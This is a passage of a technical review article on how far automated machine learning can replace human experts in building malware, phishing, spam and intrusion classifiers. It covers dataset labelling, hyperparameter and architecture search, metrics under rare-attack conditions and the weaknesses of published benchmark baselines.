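# Automated machine learning for security classifiers: how far it replaces human experts, and the risks of leaving them out

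## How automated machine learning builds a security classifier

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds a machine-learning model with little help from a specialist. The user supplies a table of examples labeled with the correct answers. The software then tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and returns the one that scores best. Research groups developed the early tools, such as Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn, in the 2010s. Google, Microsoft and Amazon now sell similar cloud services.

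A security classifier is a model that labels files, messages, web addresses or network traffic as malicious or harmless. Antivirus products and spam filters use such models alongside hand-written rules. Building a good one requires expertise in both fitting models and how attackers behave. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is meant to do much of the model fitting. Whether it still needs a security expert, and how much, depends on which part of the work it automates, so this section follows one classifier from raw files to daily use.

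A detector of malicious Windows programs is a convenient example because a large public dataset exists for it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes this dataset of 3.2 million files, gathered between September 2023 and December 2024. Nearly nine in ten of the files are Windows programs.

### Files, labels and features

Before a model can learn to detect malware, someone has to label files as malicious or harmless. Joyce and colleagues based their labels on VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. They picked files on the day of first upload and looked them up again at least 90 days later. They also made sure that every file they suspected was harmless had been rescanned at least 30 days after its first upload. They labeled a file harmless if no product had flagged it by then, and malicious if it was flagged by five or more products from companies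 with no known ties to one another. They discarded all other files.

These rules affect what the model learns. The team found 6,315 files that every product passed at first but that enough products flagged later. A model trained on same-day labels would have learned that those files were harmless. However, discarding the doubtful files probably makes the test set easier than real use, because a deployed product encounters such files every day.

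AutoML begins after all this. In *Man versus Machine*, Purwanto, Pal and colleagues (2021) tried six AutoML tools on phishing data and noted that all six needed labelled examples, one of their reasons for keeping security experts involved.

The next step is to turn each program into numbers. A feature is a measured property of an example, such as a file's size, and the EMBER format now has 2,568 of them. Some are generic, like the file's entropy (how random its bytes look). Compressing or encrypting the contents raises it. Other features come from experience with malware. One set covers the digital signature, including the gap between the certificate date and the program's compilation date. Another 88 features record the errors and warnings that a standard parser reports when it reads the file, because packed or altered malware often fails to parse cleanly.

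Software can automate part of this. *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security* (Yang, El Rajab and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to generate a large pool of new features by taking logarithms, sums, ratios and averages of the old ones, then keep those that help. The open-source tool AutoGluon, which began at Amazon, includes a version of this as of its latest release, according to AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0*. All these methods, however, can only recombine existing columns. A tool given the sizes of a file and one of its sections can find that their ratio matters, but it can't recover signature data that nobody extracted.

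Deep learning can avoid the need for hand-made features because a neural network can learn directly from raw bytes. Anderson and Roth (2018) compared the two approaches in *EMBER*, the first dataset of the series. A decision-tree model with default settings and hand-made features beat MalConv, a neural network that read whole files. This comparison covers only one pair of models from eight years ago, so it may not hold for today's networks, but it shows how much of a detector's performance can come from the people who design its features.

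### The search for a model

Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They ran it for 500 rounds with 64 leaves per tree and at least 100 files per leaf. These numbers are hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training starts. The team copied them from an earlier malware benchmark and said that better choices would likely improve the results.

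Good settings can matter as much as the type of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on product reviews in which plain logistic regression, once well tuned, reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks. Finding such settings by hand is slow, and AutoML was invented mainly to automate this step.

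The search is an optimisation problem. Yang and colleagues write it as follows:

$$A^{*}, \lambda^{*} \in \arg\min_{A,\ \lambda}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(A, \lambda, D^{(i)}_{train}, D^{(i)}_{valid}\right)$$

Here *A* is a learning algorithm, λ its hyperparameters, and *L* the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. The software trains each candidate on one part of the data and measures its loss on another part, the validation set. With K-fold cross-validation, it cuts the data into *K* pieces and uses each piece once as the validation set. It then selects the candidate with the lowest average validation loss. If the candidates also differ in their data preparation and features, the software can use the same formula to select a whole pipeline, the chain from raw data to prediction.

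The problem is awkward because the formula contains a second optimisation. To evaluate one set of hyperparameters, the software has to train a model with it, which can take hours. The practical aim, according to Franceschi and colleagues, is therefore to find reasonably good settings quickly rather than the best ones. Search methods differ mainly in how they use a limited number of trials.

Random search draws settings at random from ranges set by the user. It doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so all the trials can run at once, and it works better than one might expect. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of models for tabular data, drew 200 random configurations for most model types. There is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 draws falls in the best 1% of the search space (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The drawback is computing time,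 since testing 200 draws and the default settings with eight-fold cross-validation takes about 1,600 training runs for one model type on one training set.

Bayesian optimisation aims to use fewer trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings with high predicted scores or high uncertainty. For the malware detector, if very small trees do badly in the first twenty trials, the search might use the remaining trials on other settings. But each trial has to wait for earlier results, so the work is harder to spread over many machines.

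Evolutionary search keeps a population of pipelines, discards the weak ones, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. It works well for non-numerical choices, such as which preparation step comes first. Other methods save time by stopping unpromising candidates early. Among the tools Purwanto and colleagues tested, auto-sklearn used Bayesian optimisation, GAMA used an evolutionary algorithm, and H2O AutoML used random search.

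AutoGluon instead focused on combining models. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, often with weights fitted on validation data, so that the models' errors partly cancel out. Erickson and colleagues found that each model type generally did best when several tuned versions were combined, and that ensembles across model types did better still.

The newest AutoGluon release relies on models already trained on other tables of data, which need little or no tuning for a new table. By AutoGluon's own measurements, the release's recommended setting for machines with a graphics processor trains 27 times faster than the previous version's and outperforms that earlier setting in 67% of comparisons. Someone with no background in machine learning can therefore get a well-tuned model for an ordinary table of moderate size in minutes.

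### Searching for the shape of a neural network

Building a neural network also involves choosing its layers and how they connect. *Automated Machine Learning for Deep Learning based Malware Detection* (2023) argues for applying AutoML to malware detection because deep learning reduces the work on features but still relies on specialists to design the network. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates that design.

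Early automated searches for a model design took a great deal of computing time. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites one search that took 2,000 days of graphics processor time and another that took 3,150. Its own method needed only a few days because the software gradually adjusts a set of numerical values instead of choosing between separate designs.

The method works on a small building block that the final network repeats many times. For image networks, Liu and colleagues listed eight operations that could sit on each connection inside the block, among them several kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, and no connection at all. At the start every connection carries a weighted mixture of all eight. The mixing weights, α, describe the architecture. The ordinary network weights, *w*, do what they do in any neural network. The objective has two levels:

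$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^{*}(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

The inner line fits the network weights to the training data for a given architecture. The outer line picks the architecture whose fitted network has the lowest loss on the validation data. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the same split between training and validation data.

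Solving the inner problem completely for every small change in α would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues' software alternates between two steps. It first improves α on validation data, using a rough estimate of how *w* would respond, and then improves *w* on training data. The researchers knew of no proof that this converges, but in practice it reached a stable point with suitable settings. At the end, the software keeps the strongest operations and drops the rest. The researchers ran the search four times, chose the best block by validation score, trained the resulting network from scratch, and then measured it on a test set that the search had never used.

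That last precaution matters for every method described so far. The search fits the architecture weights to the validation data, just as training fits the network weights to the training data, so the best validation score overstates how well the winning model will perform on new data. AutoGluon's developers warn users of the same problem with the data the tool uses for tuning, and tell them to keep separate test data for the final check.

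A search also optimizes only what is in its objective, and the formula does not include resistance to attack. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks found by neural architecture search tend to be easier to attack than hand-designed ones.

### What people decide before the search starts

The formula takes the set of candidates, the data split, and the loss or score as given. People either choose these themselves or accept defaults that the tool's developers chose for a different problem.

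The set of candidates, the search space, usually embodies a good deal of expert work. Erickson and colleagues settled many of their ranges in conversation with the researchers who had invented the models. In DARTS the eight operations came from people. The 87% in the random-search example refers to the best 1% of the space that somebody drew, and says nothing about a better model outside it. (A language-model agent, which writes and runs its own code, has no such fixed list, although somebody still has to tell it what to aim for.)

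The way data is split for validation deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. By default, AutoGluon holds out random rows, or uses cross-validation when it combines models trained on different parts of the data. A random split is fine when the rows are unrelated and future data will resemble today's, but malware meets neither condition. Attackers release many variants of the same program, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the validation data. It also lets the model train on December's files and be validated on October's. Joyce and colleagues avoided this for their final test by training on the first 52 weeks and testing on the last 12, and they removed near-duplicates within each week.

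Tools can preserve time order when they split data, but only if the user knows to request it. The newest version of AutoGluon lets the user declare that the data have a time order or fall into groups, and then follows that structure in every internal split. According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, Google's tool splits by time if the user designates one column as the time column.

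The evidence for AutoML in general has a related gap. Erickson and colleagues restricted their benchmark to datasets suited to a random split, with at most 250,000 training rows, whereas the EMBER2024 training set has 2.6 million rows and a time order. When they chose their 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, they could automate only the removal of duplicates and the size checks. A person had to look at the data to apply every other criterion.

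### Measures, thresholds and the rarity of malware

A detector gives each file a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. Several measures describe how well the verdicts match the truth.

- The **true positive rate**, or recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are right.
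- **Accuracy** is the share of all files that it labels correctly.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of two shares, that of malicious files labelled correctly and that of harmless files labelled correctly.
- The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.
- **AUC** is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher number than a random harmless one.

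When malware is rare, a detector can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. If a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% catches 950. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless files, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If the false positive rate is 0.1% instead, false alarms fall to 999 and precision rises to about 49%. The table adds a third detector that labels every file harmless.

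| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every file harmless | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.900% | 50.00% | 0 |
| 95% true positives, 1% false positives | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 98.996% | 97.00% | 0.16 |
| 95% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 950 | 999 | 48.7% | 99.895% | 97.45% | 0.64 |

The useless detector has the highest accuracy of the three but a low balanced accuracy. The other two have nearly the same balanced accuracy, even though one produces ten times as many false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, that detector's false alarms take about 830 hours to dismiss, compared with 83 for the other's.

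A test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files hides the problem. The untuned EMBER2024 detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, about 99% of its alarms are correct on its own test set, where half the files are malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, less than 9% of its alarms would be correct. A high AUC can also hide the problem. This detector's AUC was above 0.99, but false positive rates below 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the width of the curve. Joyce and colleagues point out that many malware detection tasks need rates that low.

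Measuring such a low rate also requires many harmless files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the original EMBER authors' claim of a detection rate above 92.99% with under 0.1% false positives. Their test set had 100,000 harmless files, so that rate means fewer than 100 false alarms. In a validation set with 1,000 harmless files, a single false alarm would reach the 0.1% limit.

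AutoML tools have none of this information about the user's situation. AutoGluon optimises accuracy for classification unless the user names another score. AWS's cloud version defaults to AUC when there are two classes, so the same data can yield a different "best" model depending on where somebody runs the tool. AutoGluon's standard list of scores does not include the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which a malware team usually wants. To use it, somebody has to write it as a custom score.

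The threshold raises the same issue. AutoGluon uses 0.5 unless the user or a calibration step changes it. Its calibration function, *TabularPredictor.calibrate_decision_threshold*, by default tries 51 thresholds between 0 and 1, then a finer set around the best of them, and keeps the one that maximises a chosen score. Its developers caution that other scores may get worse. The threshold also needs fresh data. In *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the developers tell users never to set it on the data that trained the classifier. Calculating the threshold is easy to automate, but it is harder to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed infection, because that depends on how many analysts there are and how a blocked file affects a customer.

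### Three meanings of removing the expert

People who say that AutoML can replace the expert may mean different jobs. In the most modest version, software replaces the specialist only in choosing the model and its settings. A person still collects and labels the files, decides how to split the data and score the models, and judges the result. The tools described here were built for this version. If they choose badly, testing on a properly separated test set will show it, and the classifier usually loses some accuracy.

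More ambitious automation removes people from evaluation and release. An AutoML tool returns a trained model and a ranking of the alternatives. Before the model reaches customers, somebody normally checks whether its score is too good to be true and which kinds of harmless file it flags, then decides who should get it first and how to withdraw it if it causes problems. The ranking doesn't provide the information needed for any of these steps, and they have to be repeated for each new model. Even a routine software update can make a new model necessary. AutoGluon 1.6.0 can't load models trained with an older version, for example, and its developers tell users to retrain them.

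The most ambitious form of AutoML no longer relies on people to monitor the system in use. Yang and colleagues write about "zero-touch" networks, which are meant to run and defend themselves without human intervention, and they treat automatic updating as a separate stage of AutoML. Models need updating because attacks and normal activity both change, which is known as concept drift. Software can detect drift by comparing recent inputs with older ones or by tracking the model's error rate, and can then retrain the model on newer data.

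Monitoring a classifier's inputs can show that they have changed, but not whether the change causes more errors. Monitoring the error rate would show that, but it requires correct labels, and in EMBER2024 a file could not be labeled harmless until at least 30 days after its first upload. A monitor that waits for labels of that quality is a month behind the attackers, while one that uses quicker labels will repeat the mistakes of the antivirus products that supplied them.

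Yang and colleagues still see a role for people in such a network. One of their security requirements is that people should be able to supervise and audit the decisions its models make.

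## Benchmark comparisons on phishing, spam and network intrusion

The most limited kind of automation, in which software chooses only the model and its settings, is the easiest to test. Researchers can give the software and a person the same labeled examples, let each build a classifier, and compare the classifiers on new examples. Several teams have done roughly this for phishing, spam and network intrusion. In most of their comparisons, the software does about as well as the human side or better. But the human side was rarely an expert, and in some studies it involved almost no human work.

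### Six tools and ten phishing datasets

In 2021, Purwanto and colleagues tested whether AutoML could outperform people at phishing detection. They used ten datasets (six of emails, three of web addresses and one of web pages) with between 3,668 and 96,800 rows each. A random 75% of the rows were for training and the rest for testing. They gave each of the six AutoML tools up to an hour and eight processor cores to find a model. The team repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the scores.

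The main measure was AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. On eight of the ten datasets, the best AutoML model and the best hand-configured model scored within 0.03 of each other, with the hand-configured model ahead on two of the eight. On the other two, both email datasets with only three features each, the best AutoML model scored higher by 0.135 and 0.233.

The hand-configured models usually took much less time to produce. On one email dataset with ten features, tuning all seven took 48 seconds, and the best reached an AUC of 0.950. AutoGluon took nearly an hour to reach 0.952. The hand-configured models can lose this advantage on large datasets, because they had no time limit. On the largest dataset, the random forest alone took 33 hours, while AutoGluon ran for more than three hours despite its time limit and returned no score.

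### Who was on the human side

No outside security expert took part in the experiment. The "manually developed" models were seven standard algorithms from the scikit-learn library, including logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The researchers listed possible settings for each algorithm and used random search to draw 100 combinations, or 20 for the support vector machine. Random search is itself a simple form of AutoML, and H2O's tool also relies on it, so the experiment compared elaborate automatic search with a simpler version.

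Some of the seven models also seem to have malfunctioned. On the dataset where AutoML gained 23.3 points, logistic regression and the neural network each classified 60.3% of the emails correctly, and the support vector machine 39.7%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the first two models gave every email one label and the third gave every email the other.

The problem wasn't especially hard, either. To gauge its difficulty, the team ran a few simple classifiers on the same emails. A linear one got 5.5% of them wrong in training, and a rule that copies the label of the most similar email got 15.1% wrong. The tuned nearest-neighbor model, which works on the same principle as that rule, got 29.3% wrong on the test set. Several of the models normally need someone to rescale their inputs first, so features on very different scales could cause failures like this. That would not explain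 the decision tree and the random forest, which are insensitive to scale but still reached only 74.1% accuracy. Perhaps their ranges of settings were too narrow. A competent data scientist would have looked for the cause of these poor results.

The other big win has a similar problem. All seven hand-configured models had exactly the same accuracy on that dataset, 74.9%, which again suggests that they gave every email the same label. On one of the web-address datasets, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.214, so it would have done far better with its predictions reversed.

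Purwanto and colleagues concluded that AutoML helps most on complex problems, where the classes overlap or no single feature separates them well. They based this on correlations between AutoML's advantage and 16 measures of difficulty. But they ran 48 such tests on only ten datasets. Six passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce two or three. The two datasets with large gains also had the most suspicious baselines. The safer reading is that AutoML protected its user from some basic mistakes, which is useful but different from solving hard problems better than an expert would.

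### Features against search

Five of the ten datasets contain the same 3,668 emails. Purwanto and colleagues extracted features from them using five methods published by earlier phishing researchers, so readers can compare the effect of the features with that of the search. The scores below come from their paper's appendix.

| Source of the features | Number of features | Best AutoML AUC | Best hand-configured AUC | Difference |
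|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fette and colleagues, 2007 | 3 | 0.871 | 0.736 | +0.135 |
| Verma and Hossain, 2013 | 579 | 0.901 | 0.874 | +0.027 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2006 | 23 | 0.913 | 0.908 | +0.005 |
| Ramanathan and Wechsler, 2012 | 10 | 0.952 | 0.950 | +0.002 |
| Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018 | 791 | 0.975 | 0.983 | −0.008 |

With AutoML, AUC is 10.4 points higher on the best feature set than on the worst. Switching from hand-configured models to AutoML on the same features changes the score by less than three points in four of five cases. The exception is the three-feature dataset with the suspicious baselines. Without that dataset, the gap between the best and worst feature sets is still 7.4 points.

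More features didn't reliably help. Ramanathan and Wechsler's ten features, from a method that sorts the words of an email into topics, beat Verma and Hossain's 579 by five points. Someone had to think of using topics, and none of the six tools could have derived them from the three columns of the smallest dataset. A user without that knowledge could still run all five published feature sets through an AutoML tool and keep the best one, relying on expert work already in the literature.

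Network data offer a partial counterexample. *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (2020) describes nPrint, a program meant to do without hand-made features. It turns every bit of a packet's headers into a separate feature and always puts the same header field in the same columns. The paper compares nPrint with Nmap, a popular program that identifies devices on a network by sending them probes and examining the replies. Nmap's developers had been refining its features for more than 20 years.

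The comparison was fairer than most because the researchers separated the effect of the features from that of the model. Nmap's own matching rules did badly on cameras and streaming devices, so the researchers replaced them with AutoGluon, which had to distinguish 15 kinds of device using either Nmap's features or nPrint's raw bits. AutoGluon reached a balanced accuracy of 92.7% with Nmap's features and 95.4% with nPrint's bits, even though Nmap's features also used information from the outgoing probes, which nPrint didn't have.

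Here AutoML did better without the experts' features than with them. But the task was to identify devices, most of which have no reason to disguise themselves. Packet headers also follow a published standard that fixes the meaning of each bit. The bytes of a Windows program have no such fixed layout, and Anderson and Roth found that hand-made features worked better there than a neural network that read raw bytes. The packet bits that helped most included the port number of the reply. Each type of camera or streaming device had a characteristic open port, so the model could recognize it largely by that number, which an attacker who controls the device can often change.

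### The choice of tool

If AutoML is to replace the specialist's choice of model, it matters whether the tools agree. In *AutoML in Cybersecurity*, Saad, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested eight: AutoGluon, AutoKeras, Auto-ViML, FLAML, H2O, MLJAR, PyCaret and TPOT. They ran each with its default or recommended settings for up to two days per dataset. They announced 11 public datasets, but their tables cover nine, and the text gives results from two tools for a tenth. One dataset in the tables is labeled only "Email-1" and may combine two of the announced email collections.

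Six of the nine concern phishing, spam and other email, or network traffic. The tools performed similarly on some of them and very differently on others.

| Dataset | Lowest balanced accuracy | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 (network attacks) | 98.0% (TPOT) | 99.5% (PyCaret) |
| UCI (phishing websites) | 91.3% (H2O) | 96.7% (MLJAR) |
| Email-1 | 85.9% (AutoGluon) | 92.4% (Auto-ViML) |
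| SMS spam | 73.8% (H2O) | 90.1% (Auto-ViML) |
| Enron emails | 66.8% (H2O) | 98.8% (TPOT) |
| Bot-IoT (botnet traffic) | 67.8% (AutoKeras) | 100.0% (Auto-ViML) |

Some of these figures are less trustworthy than others, and the perfect score on botnet traffic is suspicious. But the 32-point gap between tools on the Enron emails would matter a lot to someone who had tried only one. TPOT's winning model on those emails was naive Bayes, one of the oldest and simplest spam-filtering methods. Most of the tools favored models built from decision trees.

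PyCaret has the highest average balanced accuracy in the study, 94.2%, ahead of MLJAR at 91.8%. However, PyCaret's average excludes the dataset with the lowest scores overall, because the tool failed to finish on it. On the eight datasets that both tools completed, MLJAR averages 93.5%. One of PyCaret's scores is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy the team lists for the same test.

Saad and colleagues tested whether the differences between the tools could be due to chance. They used the Friedman test, which ranks the tools on each dataset and checks whether their ranks differ more than they would if all the tools were equally good. The p-value was 0.013, so some real difference is likely. They then compared the tools two at a time with the Nemenyi test. Only two of the 28 pairs differed significantly, with MLJAR doing better than both H2O and AutoKeras. The tools in any other pair could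 be equally good. The team also seems to have run each tool only once per dataset, since it counts 72 tests for eight tools and nine datasets. How much the scores would vary between runs is therefore unknown.

Rankings also do not carry over well from study to study. An earlier comparison on SMS spam by Saeed, cited by Saad and colleagues, ranked H2O ahead of MLJAR and TPOT, but H2O came last on SMS spam in the 2025 tests. It did poorly on one of the two classes, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8%. Its overall accuracy was still 91.9% because most text messages are harmless.

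Long searches did not produce better models. AutoGluon needed about 21 seconds on the phishing websites and reached 96.6%, while H2O took 41 minutes and came last. On the botnet data, AutoKeras ran for nearly five hours and had the lowest score. Because the tools had different default time limits, these results don't show whether a given tool would improve with more time. But users can't judge a model by how long the software worked on it, and trying several tools in an afternoon may be more useful than running one all day.

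The study is weaker evidence than it first appears on whether the tools can replace experts. Saad and colleagues chose datasets on which others had recently tested hand-built models, but included no scores for hand-built models in their tables. They also did much of the skilled work before running any tool, cleaning and preparing the datasets themselves because they found that most tools needed data in table form and offered little help with converting it.

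### Learning from one class

The study's only numerical comparison with hand-built models concerns typing rhythm. The CMU Keystroke Dynamics dataset is for testing systems that check a user's identity by the timing of their keystrokes. Saad and colleagues treated this as a one-class problem, in which the model learns from examples of one class only, here the real user's typing, and must reject anything that looks different. The same approach suits detecting attacks that nobody has examples of yet.

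Only two of the eight tools could do this. H2O reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and PyCaret 86.2%. Saad and colleagues see a significant gap between these figures and the accuracies above 95% that two other research groups reported for hand-built models.

The tools' scores can't be compared reliably with those of the hand-built models, mainly because Saad and colleagues took the hand-built results from other papers and did not rerun those models on their own split of the data. One of the two hand-built models was an ordinary feedforward neural network. Such networks normally learn from examples of every class they have to distinguish, so it may have been trained on impostors' typing, which would make the task much easier. The metrics also differ, with balanced accuracy for the tools and plain accuracy for the hand-built models, but this matters less, since the two tools' plain accuracies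 were 72.6% and 85.1%. A gap of ten points or more might well remain in a fair test, but this comparison can't establish that. It is more certain that six popular tools had no way of attempting the task.

### Network intrusion

Some of the highest AutoML scores in security come from network intrusion detection, where a classifier searches connection records for attacks. *Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity* (Yang and Shami, 2024) describes a system that automates nearly every step of the work. It first generates artificial examples of any attack type that has fewer than half the average number. Next it trains six tree-based models, keeps the best three, and drops the features that contribute least to them. It then tunes the three with Bayesian optimization and trains a final model to combine their predictions.

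On CICIDS2017, a widely used set of simulated attacks, this system was 99.806% accurate and LightGBM alone was 99.770% accurate, a difference of 36 errors per 100,000 connections. The system took 36 seconds to train, and LightGBM took two. On a second dataset, recorded on a 5G test network, the accuracies were 99.956% and 99.942%. Yang and Shami point out that the system made about 16% fewer errors than LightGBM on the first dataset and 24% fewer on the second. They also admit that the datasets are simple, and they expect a larger benefit on real traffic, which they did not test.

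The two researchers also list published results from other systems, all lower than their own. These include 98.0% accuracy on CICIDS2017 for OE-IDS, which Yang and colleagues count among the state-of-the-art AutoML systems for intrusion detection. A single decision tree reaches 99.6% in Yang and Shami's own table. One tree is unlikely to be better than an optimized ensemble, so the groups probably prepared the data differently. If they did, a ranking assembled from published scores is weak evidence of which method is best.

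NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, is more demanding. Its separate test file has a different mix of attacks from the training data. In *An AutoML-based approach for Network Intrusion Detection*, Gyimah, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2024) used MLJAR to separate attacks from normal traffic. MLJAR's combined model was 90% accurate, while individual random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM models were 78% to 80% accurate.

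A gain of ten points is surprising because the combined model consists of variants of XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM. The researchers credit the combination but do not show where the extra accuracy comes from. The individual models had some tuning, but the random forest's trees had a maximum depth of four, which is very shallow for 125,973 training records with 41 features. Each tree could apply at most four tests to a record.

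*Evaluation of AutoML Frameworks for IDS under Imbalanced Data Conditions* (Silva, Vilas Boas and de Figueiredo, 2026) provides a check on those baselines. It tested nine tools on the harder version of NSL-KDD, in which the classifier must also name the type of attack, and compared the results with those of published hand-built models. One of these models, a random forest from 2024, was 90.1% accurate across the five classes. It must be at least as accurate at separating attacks from normal traffic, since confusing one attack with another no longer counts as an error. So, assuming that both groups used the standard test file, a hand-built random forest matched MLJAR's 90% on a harder task, while the random forest that represented conventional methods in Gyimah and colleagues' study was 78% accurate.

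### Rare attacks

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on NSL-KDD because its five classes differ greatly in size. The classes are normal traffic and four types of attack: denial of service, probing, remote-to-local (an outsider gains access to a machine) and user-to-root (an ordinary user gains full control of it). The training file has 67,343 records of normal traffic and 45,927 of denial of service, but only 995 of remote-to-local and 52 of user-to-root. Silva and colleagues therefore emphasized macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes and gives each the same weight regardless of size.

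| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built random forest | 90.1% | 71.1% |
| Hand-built voting ensemble | 85.2% | 69.8% |
| Hand-built gradient boosting | 90.5% | 69.0% |
| PyCaret | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| Hand-built deep learning | 79.7% | 59.3% |
| AutoGluon | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| The seven other tools | 71% to 77% | 48% to 53.7% |

Eight of the nine tools scored below 60%, which is what a classifier would score if it were perfect on the three common classes but never recognized either of the rare attacks. Silva and colleagues don't give separate scores for each attack type, so it is unclear what the tools missed, but they attribute the low averages mainly to the rare attacks.

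The training file contains few user-to-root attacks. Several tools set aside 20% of the file to choose between candidate models, which leaves about ten user-to-root examples for judging each one. The test file also has a different mix of attacks. Remote-to-local attacks make up 0.8% of the training data and 12.2% of the test data, so even a search that works perfectly on the training file will favor models suited to the wrong mix. This may be why LazyPredict, which only runs a list of models with default settings, scored 52% and beat four tools that do search.

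Silva and colleagues attribute PyCaret's lead to its ensembles and thorough tuning. Another possible reason is that PyCaret can create artificial examples of rare classes, though only if the user switches this on. The choice of which score to optimize can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers set auto-sklearn and FLAML to maximize macro-F1 and the two tools still reached only 51% and 48%.

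The better hand-built models came from developers who knew the dataset. They selected features, removed some of the common examples and gave rare classes more weight. Their models may also have had an unfair advantage, because researchers have used the NSL-KDD test file for years, and anyone who tries many variants and publishes the best one is partly fitting the model to that file. The AutoML tools ran close to their default settings. The hand-built models' lead of three to five points over PyCaret could therefore be partly due to selective publication.

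### How much the weak baselines matter

Purwanto and colleagues concluded that AutoML consistently matches or beats manual development. Their data support this when manual development means running a quick random search over standard algorithms and accepting the result. Gyimah and colleagues' baselines were also weak, and Yang and Shami's best single models came within a few hundredths of a point of the automated system. Only the hand-built models in Silva and colleagues' table had received real attention from specialists, and three of them beat every AutoML tool.

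None of these teams had a working security specialist build a competing model from the same data in the same amount of time. Saad and colleagues note that little research compares AutoML with models tuned by domain experts, and newer work hasn't filled the gap. For instance, Al Naqshbandi's *Automated Machine Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two AutoML tools, FLAML and TPOT.

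A defender of AutoML could answer that this is the wrong standard for the many organizations that have no machine-learning specialist and aren't going to hire one. Their alternative to AutoML is a model that somebody builds from a tutorial, with default settings and perhaps unscaled features. Purwanto and colleagues' faulty baselines are then quite realistic, and the 23-point gain over them is a reasonable guess at how much the software can help a beginner who makes such mistakes.

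This reply is convincing about model fitting, but an organization without a specialist also has nobody to do the work that researchers did outside the automated search in these studies, such as extracting features from raw emails, choosing a score and noticing when a result looks wrong. On the same emails where AutoML gained 23 points, GAMA produced models with an average AUC of 0.984 that labeled only 64% of the emails correctly. The models ranked the emails very well, but the threshold for labeling them was probably wrong. A beginner who looked only at the AUC would put the filter into service without noticing this problem, which a specialist could fix in minutes.

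## Benchmark comparisons on malware, and the effect of the chosen score

Because malware is rare, an antivirus product must raise very few false alarms. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) write in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that products usually need a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. AutoML tools normally optimize other scores, such as accuracy or AUC. In malware detection, the choice of score has mattered at least as much as the quality of the search.

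### Two public collections

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets of Windows programs. EMBER-2018 is the second release in the EMBER series and holds features from a million files. It has 600,000 labeled files for training and 200,000 for testing, and half of each set is malicious. All the test files appeared later than the training files. Elastic, the software company that hosts the dataset, warns that the 2018 files were chosen to be harder to classify than those from 2017.

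The other collection, *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020), comes from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. It contains nearly 20 million files gathered between January 2017 and April 2019, with the same features as EMBER-2018. Harang and Rudd split the files by date into 12.7 million for training, 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. They wanted a larger dataset partly because EMBER has too few test files to reliably measure false positive rates of 0.1% or lower. At 0.1%, a detector raises 100 false alarms on the EMBER-2018 test set and about 2,800 on SOREL-20M's. SOREL-20M also records how many antivirus products flagged each file and tags the malware with labels such as "adware" or "downloader".

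### A search over 150 networks

In *Automated Machine Learning for Deep Learning based Malware Detection* (2023), Brown, Gupta and Abdelsalam ran an automated search on both datasets using plain feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its output to the next.

The software first drew 150 network shapes at random. Each had 1 to 14 layers, all of the same width, which ranged from 128 to 1,920 units in steps of 128. The software trained each network for 25 passes through the EMBER-2018 data, or 10 through the SOREL-20M data, and kept the shape with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the validation set.

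Next, a form of Bayesian optimization tuned the learning rate and a few other hyperparameters of the winning network architecture, again to maximize F1. The software then trained that network once more, kept the version from the training pass with the best validation F1, and evaluated it on the test set.

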